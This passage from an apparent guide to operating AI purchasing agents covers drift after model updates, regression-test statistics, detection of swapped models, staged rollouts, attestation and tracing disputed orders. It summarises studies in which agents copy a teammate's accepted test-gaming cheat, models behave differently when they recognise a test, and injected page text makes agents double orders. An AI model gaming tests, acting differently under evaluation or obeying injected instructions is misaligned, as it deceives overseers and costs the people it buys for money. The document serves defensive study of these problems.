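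Allouah and colleagues also repeated their experiment about seven weeks after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew, although the model's name stayed the same. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.4 in the first run and by 1.9 in the second.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that adapt to feedback. A date-stamped version of GPT-4o produced a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight runs in June. The study concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed one, and a fault in the measuring software could also produce eight exact zeros.

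*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. It detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The true number could be higher or lower, because the study excluded small shifts and had no independent record of changes to check its results against. It also measured changes in the probability of single words, and such changes may not affect what an agent buys.

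### Edited instructions and accumulated notes

A short edit to an agent's prompt can change its purchases more than a new model does. Allouah and colleagues tested two prompts that differed only in the sentence "The user is price sensitive." A 10% price cut raised the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would select a product by about 20% without the sentence and by 81% with it. The operator might want this effect, but someone who added the sentence to save a few dollars on coffee could also change how the agent chooses a refrigerator.

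Skill files are harder to supervise because agents can edit them too. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, developed a way to score an edit without running the agent. They tested it on one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data, using 63 public skill files. The method works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns the old and new versions of the file into two lists of 4,096 numbers that represent their meaning. Software scales each list to the same length.
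2. The software subtracts the old list from the new one and scales the difference, giving *d*.
3. It calculates a score, *d* · *w* + *b*. The list *w* and the number *b* come from earlier edits that people or a language model had labelled. A positive score means that the edit makes the agent more likely to seek sensitive data.

The researchers wrote an altered version of each file, and a second for five of them, making 68 pairs. The score had the right sign for 62 pairs (91.2%). Keyword rules were right for 63.2%, and GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when asked directly. An operator checking a few edits a week should therefore ask a strong model. The scoring method makes more sense for thousands of edits, because it is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit.

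All the edits in the test deliberately increased or decreased the trait, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm about a corrected spelling mistake or a new delivery address. Leshin and colleagues also scored the text of the files but didn't measure what agents did after the edits. To detect edits that encourage overspending, an operator would need a new set of labelled examples.

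The wholesaler could in principle use this method on the shop's agent. Leshin and colleagues describe a system in which the shop's computer calculates *d* and a trusted server calculates the score, so the wholesaler never sees the private files. But a dishonest operator could submit harmless files and leave out the real ones.

There is less evidence about ordinary memories. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put 100 earlier exchanges full of harmful medical advice before each test question and found little or no detectable drift in a small model that reasoned before answering. This is mildly reassuring about old conversations, but the test didn't cover a purchasing agent's notes, which may contain false facts that the agent has good reason to use.

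### Habits that spread between agents

Other agents can also change how an agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

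When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

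Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating didn't always last. When these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation. If a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents who had started with an empty record.

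The choice of model again made a large difference. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted. It reported the faulty test every time and never copied the cheat.

Purchasing agents could cheat in a similar way. Suppose an operator's agents share a log, and one of them splits a $300 order into two $150 orders because any order above $200 needs the owner's approval. If the log marks both orders as successful, other agents may copy the method. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% figure doesn't predict how often agents would split orders. But it is good evidence that an agent that passes every test alone may still behave badly in a group. The operator should therefore include other agents' messages and records in some of the tests.

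### Comparing an agent before and after a change

To tell drift from an agent's ordinary variation between runs, the operator can use a regression test, which repeats the same tasks before and after a change:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the agent's real work. For the shop, these might include an ordinary reorder, a repeated bill, a sudden price rise and a message with new bank details. Simulated sellers keep real money out of the test.
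2. Define failures as actions, such as "the agent paid more than the budget". Ordinary software can then count them without judging the agent's explanation.
3. Run the tasks many times with the current agent. Save the results along with the model's name, its settings, the instructions and a copy of the memory.
4. Run the tasks again without changing anything. Kaplan calls this a null test, and it shows how much the results vary by chance.
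5. Change one thing, restore the saved memory and repeat the tasks.
6. Compare the failure rates.

If the old model is still available, the operator should run the old and new models on the same day. Facchini could do this for only one of four pairs, because the other three old models were no longer available through the original service. In those three comparisons, the effect of the new model cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed during the year.

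Suppose the shop's agent breaks its budget in 4 of 400 runs before an update and in 16 of 400 afterwards. The rates are 1% and 4%, and the rate across all 800 runs is 20/800, or 2.5%. The usual test divides the difference between the rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (0.04 − 0.01) / √(0.025 × 0.975 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.7

A value above about 2 is conventionally significant. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 0.7% of such comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives 1.1%. The operator has good reason to think the new version exceeds the budget more often, but the size of the increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

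This calculation assumes that the 400 runs are independent. If the operator ran 20 tasks 20 times each, most of the new violations might come from a single task, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar currency. The agent would then have a real problem with that invoice, but the result would be weak evidence about its other work. Kaplan avoids this by treating each question as the unit of evidence, even if the test includes several versions of it.

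Facchini's results show how much this choice can matter. Counting every response separately, the smaller preference for elite universities was significant, with *p* = 0.029. Grouping the responses by the founder's name, which appeared in many of them, raised *p* to 0.585. (Both figures include a correction for testing nine effects at once.)

That correction matters for the shop too. An operator who checks 20 independent kinds of failure, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Combining the results into one score isn't a good solution, because an improvement in one area can hide a decline in another. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven traits didn't change, although some individual traits clearly did. The operator could instead choose two or three costly failures to test for in advance, and treat alarms about the rest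 as reasons to investigate further.

When a failure rate rises, the saved runs can help the operator find the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing how often the agent takes each action at each step. If the old version looked up earlier receipts before 95% of payments and the new one does so before only 60%, that drop is a likely explanation for the repeated payments.

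### How many runs are enough

Rare failures take many runs to measure. If *p*₁ is the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one, the approximate number of runs needed for each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

| Rise in the failure rate | Runs needed for each version |
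|---|---|
| From 1% to 4% | About 420 |
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A test with no failures can also be misleading. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. For a shop that places ten orders a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about three bad orders a month.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 20 to 50 runs for a regression test. That is enough to notice that an agent has stopped working, but far too few to reliably detect rare payment errors. An agent that fails 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

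Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes that tests return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive" so that a small test doesn't count as a clean result. Bhardwaj estimates that one complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 2,300 runs of each version would cost $23,000 to $69,000. The experiments in the paper cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At that rate, the same test would cost about $140. An operator that serves thousands of shops could easily afford $140, and even the higher price might be reasonable for an agent that handles large payments.

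Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this saved 78% of the runs. It requires a test designed for repeated checks, because an operator who recalculates the ordinary *z* after every batch and stops when it passes 2 will raise far too many false alarms.

Testers can also get by with fewer runs if they record more about each one. Bhardwaj's "behavioural fingerprint" describes features such as which tools the agent used and how much it reasoned. It detected 86% of changes in a setting where counting passes and failures detected none. But a changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the agent performs worse, so the operator still has to find out whether the change affects payments.

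### Detecting a swapped model

An operator may pay for one model and receive another. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the right one, which means storing its numbers less precisely. If the provider offers attestation (cryptographic evidence of which model is running), the operator can use that. Otherwise the operator has to judge from the model's answers whether it is the one they paid for.

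Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. One comes from the service under test and the other from a trusted copy of the model. Their best test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, a word or part of a word. It then calculates:

distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two collections

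Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service also match in 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, as expected for the same model. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the software repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two collections and recalculates the distance.

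With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. (A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text.) Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024. Each test cost less than $1, and 11 of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Some of these services may have had harmless technical differences, and the test doesn't measure whether the answers were worse.

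The test is weaker when the two models are similar. In a harder version that compared individual characters, it caught every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between certain Llama models. The test also needs trusted answers to compare against. Nobody outside the company can run a private copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so the operator has to compare today's answers with ones saved earlier from the same service. This can reveal a change but can't show that the service was genuine to begin with.

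Regular checks need to be cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts with two almost equally likely continuations, because even a slight change in the model then noticeably shifts its answers. In tests on deliberately altered models, this method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only a model's answers.

A dishonest provider can try to evade all these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes two ways. The provider can recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or it can use a cheaper model for a random share of requests. If it substitutes 5% of answers, a sample of 250 contains only about 12 or 13 from the wrong model.

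*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this partial substitution by calculating how unlikely each answer would be under the genuine model. The test needs a copy of that model, so it works only for open-weight models. It also has to allow for differences in hardware and settings between honest providers running the same model. It is designed to flag any honest service no more than 10% of the time. That is acceptable for a first warning, but an operator who checked 50 honest services could expect up to five false accusations.

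The wholesaler can't use these methods on the shop's agent, because the wholesaler only receives orders and has no direct access to the model. The methods also wouldn't detect drift caused by memory or an edited prompt. For most operators, testing payment behaviour is a better use of money than testing the model's identity, because it measures the harm they care about, whatever the cause.

### What the tests can miss

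Some failures are too rare to find before an update goes live. If an agent pays the wrong supplier once in 10,000 orders, even 2,300 test runs would probably not produce the error. An operator whose agents place 5,000 orders a day would see it about every two days. The operator could first give the update to a small share of shops and compare their rates of disputes, refunds and refused payments with those of the other shops. This exposes a few customers to the risk, so their spending limits should be low.

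Even a large test can cover the wrong situations. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no specific test for flattery before release. In research by MacDiarmid and colleagues, described by Kaplan, extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A purchasing agent therefore needs tests in which it uses its tools and makes simulated payments.

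An agent's settings can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would seek resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning switched on, it gave the desired answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than a model trained on good advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap grew to 30.4 points with reasoning switched off. An operator who tests an agent with full reasoning and then turns it down to save money could miss this kind of change.

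The hardest problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Kaplan cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to know it was being evaluated. However, Knecht and colleagues found that models which mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual, and in Kaplan's experiments drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests.

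The operator can make a test harder for the agent to detect by replaying real orders, with private details replaced, through the harness and tools that the agent normally uses. Obvious signs of a test, such as shops called "Test Store 1" and prices that are always round numbers, are easy to avoid. The operator can also compare the agent's failure rate in tests with its rate on real orders of the same kind. If the agent refuses every repeated bill in the test but pays some of them for real customers, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour on real orders, whether or not it detected the test.

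## Managing model and software updates

Tests can show that a new version of the shop's agent is worse than the old one, but keeping the old one is risky too. A 14-day wait before installing any update would have kept out the hostile version of postmark-mcp, because a public warning appeared after nine days. But if an update fixes a flaw like the one in Mittwald's connector, the same wait gives attackers two more weeks to exploit the flaw. Waiting helps only if another company installs the update first and notices the problem.

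An operator that rents its model from a provider can't refuse every update for long, because it has to switch to another model when the provider retires the current one.

### How long a pinned model lasts

Version pinning means fixing an agent to one named version of a model or software component. With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, the operator does this by putting the version's exact name in each request. But some names are aliases that the provider redirects to newer models. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An alias can also look like a fixed version. In May, Google listed `gemini-2.0-flash` on its cloud platform as an alias for `gemini-2.0-flash-001`.

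OpenAI's retirement policy and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give minimum notice periods. Google's release notes for the Gemini API, its service for developers, give dates for individual models but no general minimum.

| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
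| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Gemini API | None, 14 days and 29 days in recent cases | Google sends them to another model in those cases |
| Google Cloud (terms from May) | Google announces a date after it releases the next stable version | They fail |

OpenAI may give less than its minimum notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seems to be half its minimum for models of that kind. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down the dated version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested for hidden changes. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but that model failed nearly all the trap tasks in Chen and colleagues' payment benchmark. An operator should test a provider's recommended replacement before switching to it.

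Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will remain available until at least 22 September 2027. These dates don't apply on Amazon Bedrock or on the version of Google's cloud service that Google manages itself, because those platforms set their own. Even Google's two services can differ. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why one listed 20 October 2026 as the model's retirement date and the other listed none. DigitalOcean, which rents out other companies' models, normally emails its customers 14 days before a retirement.

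Google's practice of rerouting requests weakens pinning the most. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and announced on 8 October that requests naming this model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an operator that had pinned the exact name eight weeks earlier was getting a different model. In September, Google said that its 2.5 models would stay available until further notice. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, and Gemini 4 Carbon will replace Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release.

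Rerouting suits a chatbot, whose users would rather have a slightly different answer than an error message. For an agent that spends money, a failed request is usually safer. An untested model could pay the wrong bill before anyone notices a problem, whereas if the shop's agent stops, the owner will run short of coffee and complain. The operator can prevent untested payments by storing each model's rerouting date in the harness and blocking payments from that date until the replacement has passed its tests. This doesn't help when Google announces the change on the day it happens, so somebody also has to check the announcements daily.

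An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the computers and maintain the software that runs the model.

### Listing every part that can change

The model's name is only one entry in the list that the operator needs. Here is part of an invented inventory for the shop's agent:

```
model          claude-opus-5-5, high reasoning
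               retires: not before 22 September 2027
harness        version 4.2.1, digest 7c1e
instructions   edited 31 October, digest 90ab
price plug-in  version 1.4, one hook: session start
bookkeeping    remote connector, description digest 55d0
memory         copy saved 30 November
```

The digests are shortened here. The harness can recompute them each morning and stop if one has changed without approval.

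The operator can pin the harness and the price plug-in by keeping its own copies and turning off automatic updates, but it can't pin the bookkeeping connector, which runs on another company's server. The harness can detect a change in the description that the connector sends to the model, but not a change in the connector's hidden code, so the connector should have no access to payments.

Providers can withdraw settings as well as models. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic tells developers to use instructions to guide the model instead. An operator that used a low temperature to make purchases more consistent has to rewrite its instructions and test them again, even if it keeps the same model.

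### Installing security fixes first

A security fix can't wait for weeks of testing if attackers already know about the flaw. The operator can handle it separately:

1. On the day of the warning, switch off the affected connector or plug-in, or remove its access to payments.
2. Get the fix from the publisher's known address and compare it with the old version. A repair to one function shouldn't add a hook or contact a new website.
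3. Run a short test, perhaps 50 simulated purchases, to confirm that the agent still works.
4. Install the fix for every shop within two days, under a lower spending cap.
5. Run the full tests afterwards and restore the normal cap if the agent passes.

The comparison in step 2 matters because an attacker can present a hostile update as an urgent fix, and the harness may load its new hooks without the operator's approval. If the publisher has bundled the fix with new features, the operator should look for a version that contains only the fix. If there isn't one, it may be better to leave the plug-in switched off while the full tests run, since the shop can manage without automatic price updates for a week.

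### Releasing other updates in stages

Suppose the operator, which serves 1,000 shops that place 5,000 orders a day, wants to replace the model. It first runs the acceptance tests described earlier, changing only the model. Across 420 runs, it might require no payments to unapproved accounts, no repeated payments and no significant rise in orders over budget. OpenAI likewise advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching.

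A model that passes can then start making real purchases for a few shops:

| Stage | Shops | Daily cap for each shop | Length | Most the updated agents can spend in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | $250 | 14 days | $5,000 |
| Second | 200 | $250 | 7 days | $50,000 |
| Full release | 1,000 | $500 | No limit | $500,000 |

The $180 coffee order still goes through under the lower cap, and the owner can approve larger orders by hand. The first stage lasts two weeks because an owner who checks the accounts weekly may take that long to find and report a mistake. The 20 shops should include some that buy in unusual ways, such as from foreign suppliers, and their owners should agree to take part.

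The payment company should enforce the lower cap, but an AP2 mandate specifies the agent's key, not its model. A mandate that the owner signed for the old model therefore still works for the new one. The operator can give the updated agent a new key, so each owner has to sign a new mandate with the lower cap.

During the first stage, the operator returns to the old version if the new one:

- pays an account that the owner has not approved
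- pays the same bill twice
- has 22 or more disputed orders out of about 1,400, if the old version would normally have about 14.

If the orders are independent, the last threshold has about a 3% chance of a false alarm and about a 90% chance of detecting a doubled dispute rate. A single case is enough to reach either of the first two, because each involves money that the shop may not recover. If the new version reaches none of the three thresholds, the operator moves to the second stage and applies the same rules, but raises the dispute limit to match the larger number of orders.

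Rolling back to the old version means restoring the whole inventory. Restoring only the model would leave in place any notes the new model had written, including false ones. The operator should restore the saved memory and then add back genuine changes, such as a supplier's new address, after checking them. Rolling back doesn't reverse payments that have already settled, and the operator also has to cancel any open orders the owner doesn't want.

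A rollback is possible only while the old model is available, so the retirement date limits how many times the operator can attempt an update. If the tests take a week, one complete attempt takes 7 + 14 + 7 = 28 days. Anthropic's 60 days' notice allows two attempts, with four days left over, and OpenAI's six months allows six. The 14 days between Google's announcement about Gemini 4 Argon and the rerouting would cover only half of one attempt. An operator that depends on a service with such short notice should start testing a replacement as soon as one appears, and keep a second approved model from another provider.

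### Telling the wholesaler about a change

Meanwhile, the wholesaler keeps receiving validly signed orders from the same web address. Providers tell their direct customers before they retire a model, but the wholesaler isn't a direct customer. It may have given the shop 30 days to pay because of a good record that dates largely from the old model.

One remedy is to put version information in the agent's credential, the signed record it shows to others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, proposes fields for the model's version, architecture, fine-tuning and configuration, and a digest of its weights (the numbers it learns in training). A version number is easy to read, but the operator decides when to change it and could rewrite the agent's instructions without updating the number.

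A signed list of components, with a digest for each, makes such an omission harder. But a digest changes just as completely after a spelling correction as after a new instruction to favour one supplier, so a wholesaler that reacted to every change would soon stop paying attention. The list could also reveal private information about the shop's suppliers or software, so the operator may prefer to share the digests without the files.

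A notice of material changes gives the wholesaler something it can act on. The notice might look like this:

```
Agent:     shopagents.example
From:      8 December 2026
Change:    model, Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5
Reason:    old model retires on 22 January 2027
Tests:     420 payment runs, no wrong payees
Rollout:   20 shops first, $250 daily cap
```

The two companies need to agree in advance which changes count as material. A new model, a new payment tool and new spending instructions should count, while a corrected product name shouldn't. Edits to the instructions are the hardest to classify, because even a short edit can matter. The operator could settle doubtful cases by running the acceptance tests and sending a notice if the results change significantly.

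Card networks or marketplaces could also require new certification after a material change. This would give the wholesaler an independent opinion, but it could delay urgent repairs. Anthropic's list implies three releases of its Claude Fable model between June and November, so an operator using each one would need three new certificates in five months. A certifier could instead approve the operator's testing procedure once and inspect its records from time to time.

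Finally, a marketplace could give less weight to ratings from before the update. Suppose Beans Direct has 200 ratings averaging 96, changes its model, and then receives ten ratings averaging 80. A plain average falls only from 96 to 95.2. If each old rating counts for a tenth of a new one, the average falls to 90.7, and buyers get an earlier warning. Erasing the old ratings would lower the average to 80 but discard good evidence about the company's owner, stock and deliveries, which did not change.

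A harsh reset also discourages operators from reporting updates, because they would lose business. Some would hide updates, and others would put off security fixes. The wholesaler can avoid this problem by leaving the rating alone and reducing the shop's credit for the next ten orders. It should treat an announced update more gently than one it discovers by accident.

### How attestation works

All these proposals depend on the operator's honesty about what is running. Attestation is meant to replace some of that trust with cryptographic evidence. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a version designed for agents from different companies. Applied to the shop, it works as follows:

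1. The operator runs a certificate authority, a service that issues signed identity documents. The wholesaler obtains that authority's public key in advance.
2. The authority issues an identity token for the shop's agent. The token contains the approved model, the list of approved tools and a digest of the approved instructions.
3. When the agent sends an order, software on its own computer measures the same three things as they are now and produces a signed report.
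4. The wholesaler receives the order, the token and the report, and checks the signatures.
5. The wholesaler's software compares the report with the token. If anything differs, it refuses the order before the wholesaler's own agent reads it.

In this simplified example, someone has altered the instructions:

```
                Token          Report
model           opus-5-5       opus-5-5
tools           catalogue,     catalogue,
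                payments       payments
instructions    90ab           3f17
```

An ordinary signature check would accept this order, but the comparison exposes the different instructions.

The same comparison can't reveal a change that the operator has approved. If the operator moves the agent to another model, its certificate authority issues a new token, and the new report matches that token. To notice the update, the wholesaler has to save the previous token and compare it with the new one. Attestation therefore protects mainly against unauthorised changes, and it supplements change notices but doesn't replace them.

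### What each project tested

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack, most of them 75 times, using five fairly old models. The simulated agents handled university records and had no money to spend. Adding attestation to the identity checks had these effects:

| Unauthorised change | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
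| A poisoned tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered instructions | 27% | 100% |

The zero is the most informative number in the table. The substitute model carried out its task, so neither the conversation nor the model's own caution revealed the swap. The perfect scores are less surprising, because software that compares two names or digests always detects a difference. The test compared tools by the names of their modules and functions, so a hostile update that kept those names, as the one that added a line of code to postmark-mcp might have done, could probably have passed.

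The simulation also left out the check that matters most to the wholesaler, in which the organisation receiving a request checks the sender's agent. All eight organisations ran inside one program, which compared values directly instead of using signed reports. In the example of a request between two organisations, the receiver checked only its own agent. The researchers have released a separate package that lets a receiver check the sender, but their results don't come from it. They searched several other open-source tools in October and found none with this feature.

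The system stopped 84% of attacks with all its defences on, up from 43%, and normal tasks succeeded about as often as before. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, so delay is unlikely to be an obstacle, although the researchers didn't test the system under heavy traffic.

Ramil and colleagues present their design through definitions, proofs and a worked example. They suggest existing software that could implement it, but they did not build or test it. The design records a digest of the model's weights on a blockchain, but a counterparty can't recalculate the digest later because the owner keeps the weights private. The design therefore looks for a swapped model indirectly, by comparing the agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour.

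In their example, a trading agent normally takes 200 milliseconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 15. The software allows a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 raises an alarm but 230 doesn't. They prove that the check detects a swap whenever at least one measured behaviour moves outside its permitted range, but acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how often real swaps would do this. A slow network could also raise the alarm, and a dishonest operator could choose a substitute that responds at the normal speed.

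The wholesaler can use the same idea without any new credential by monitoring order sizes, which are more closely tied to its own losses. If the shop usually orders 20 bags with a standard deviation of 2, the wholesaler could phone to confirm any order outside the range of 14 to 26. This would catch a doubled order, whatever caused it. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had started paying too much, and the wholesaler would have little reason to object to overpayment.

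### Why a verified model can still behave badly

Even if the wholesaler has perfect proof that an agent runs Claude Sonnet 5.5 with its approved instructions, the agent may well pay every repeat bill, as the genuine model did in the payment benchmark. The instructions could also be careless, or the operator could have written them to favour a supplier that pays it a commission.

An agent can also go wrong while every measured part stays the same. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the system stopped 52% of prompt injections both with and without attestation. Their three measurements don't cover memory, so an agent with a false bank account number in its notes would still match its token.

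Attestation is more useful when combined with behavioural tests. If an independent laboratory publishes results for an exact combination of model, tools and instructions, the wholesaler can use an attestation report that matches that combination to confirm that the results apply to the agent placing the order. Without such results, the wholesaler knows which model it is dealing with but little about how that model handles money.

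The report is also only as reliable as the computer that produces it. An attacker who controls the computer running the shop's agent can send the approved values no matter what software is running, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system would not detect this. Special hardware could make reports harder to fake by measuring the software and signing the result with a key that ordinary programs can't reach. Neither project includes such hardware. Ramil and colleagues left it out so that their design would work on ordinary computers.

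The operator of an agent that uses a hosted model never has the weights, so it can't compute their digest. Its computer can usually report only the model name it sent to the provider or the name the provider returned. On 9 October, an honest operator could have reported the pinned name, Gemini 3.7 Flash, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was choosing the purchases. Hardware in the operator's office wouldn't help, since the model runs in Google's data centre.

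Stronger proof would have to come from the provider. It could publish a digest for each model and use hardware in its data centre to sign a statement linking every answer to that digest. The wholesaler would still have to trust the provider about which model the digest belonged to, and the hardware maker about the signature. That effort might be worthwhile for an agent that moves millions of dollars. For a $180 coffee order, the wholesaler would do better to require the operator by contract to announce model changes, and to ask for payment in advance for a few weeks after each change.

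## Responding when a trusted agent misbehaves

Suppose the shop's owner finds a $360 charge for 40 bags of coffee, twice the usual order, and tells the wholesaler that nobody wanted them. The owner should first ask whether a colleague requested extra coffee. If nobody did, the order may have come from an impostor, a hijacked agent or an agent whose behaviour had changed.

### Finding the cause of a disputed order

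The operator and the wholesaler can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Check the signature on the request. If it is missing or invalid, the order probably came from an impostor.
2. Look for the order in the operator's log. If the signature is valid but the log has no such order, someone may have stolen the key.
3. Read the log backwards from the order. A new instruction in a product page, an odd tool call or an unfamiliar hook suggests a compromise.
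4. Compare the shop with the operator's other customers. If many of them began buying too much after Friday's release, the likely cause is drift.

Each of these signs can mislead.

| Evidence | Likely cause | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid signature | Impostor | A technical fault affecting the real agent | Look for the order in the operator's log |
| Valid signature, but no order in the log | Stolen key | A replayed signature, or a log that an intruder has edited | Compare the signature with a separate record of every use of the key |
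| Valid signature and a suspicious instruction | Compromise | An ordinary mistake, if the instruction had no effect | Repeat the purchase without the instruction |
| Many customers affected after a release | Drift | A hostile plug-in update, or a poisoned page that all the agents read | Repeat the purchase with the old version |
| One customer affected, with no release | Compromise | Accumulated memory | Repeat the purchase with an earlier copy of the memory |

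The separate record of key use can help identify a stolen key, because a thief who copies the key and signs orders on another computer leaves no entry in it. A malicious plug-in that uses the operator's own signing software does leave an entry, but the agent's log won't show the model proposing that order.

Sometimes there are two causes. Suppose the log shows a product page that told agents to double their orders, and the operator had also just changed the model. The operator could repeat the purchase 50 times in each of four simulated conditions and get these invented results:

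| | Double orders with the instruction | Double orders without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| New model | 38 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The instruction on the page triggered the bad orders, but the old model almost never followed it, so the operator should both block the page and go back to the old model. If the new model had doubled the order even without the instruction, drift alone could have explained the charge.

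### Records to keep beforehand

None of these checks is possible unless the right people have already saved the evidence.

| Record | Who should hold it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The full request, its time of arrival and the public key used to check it | Wholesaler | Whether the signature matches the order |
| Every use of the private key | Operator, on a separate computer | Whether someone used a copy of the key |
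| The text the model read, its proposals, tool calls and hooks | Operator | Who or what directed the agent |
| Versions of the model, software, instructions and memory | Operator | What changed, and when |
| Mandates, payment tokens and receipts | Payment companies and the owner | What the owner allowed |

The operator can protect its log by adding to each entry a digest of the previous one. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later digest. If the operator also sends the latest digest to the payment company every evening, nobody can secretly rewrite the log up to that point. This doesn't show that the entries were true when they were written.

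In September 2026, six banks called for a record of what the customer asked for and authorised, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A full record would contain private information, such as the shop's suppliers and prices. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent partly addresses this problem with a record that shows each party only the details needed to investigate fraud or settle a dispute.

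Purchases that involve several agents are harder to trace. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, warns that a flaw in one agent can cause errors in others and hide where the problem began. Operators could make tracing easier by attaching the same transaction number to every message about an order.

GLEIF (2026), a foundation that manages identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can allocate liability, but that reliable proof of authority and evidence for disputes are missing. Card companies are still working on that proof. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind chip-card standards, released a draft framework on 1 September for establishing that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. But good records won't settle every case, because the law is also unclear about some hijacked agents.

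### Monitoring live payments

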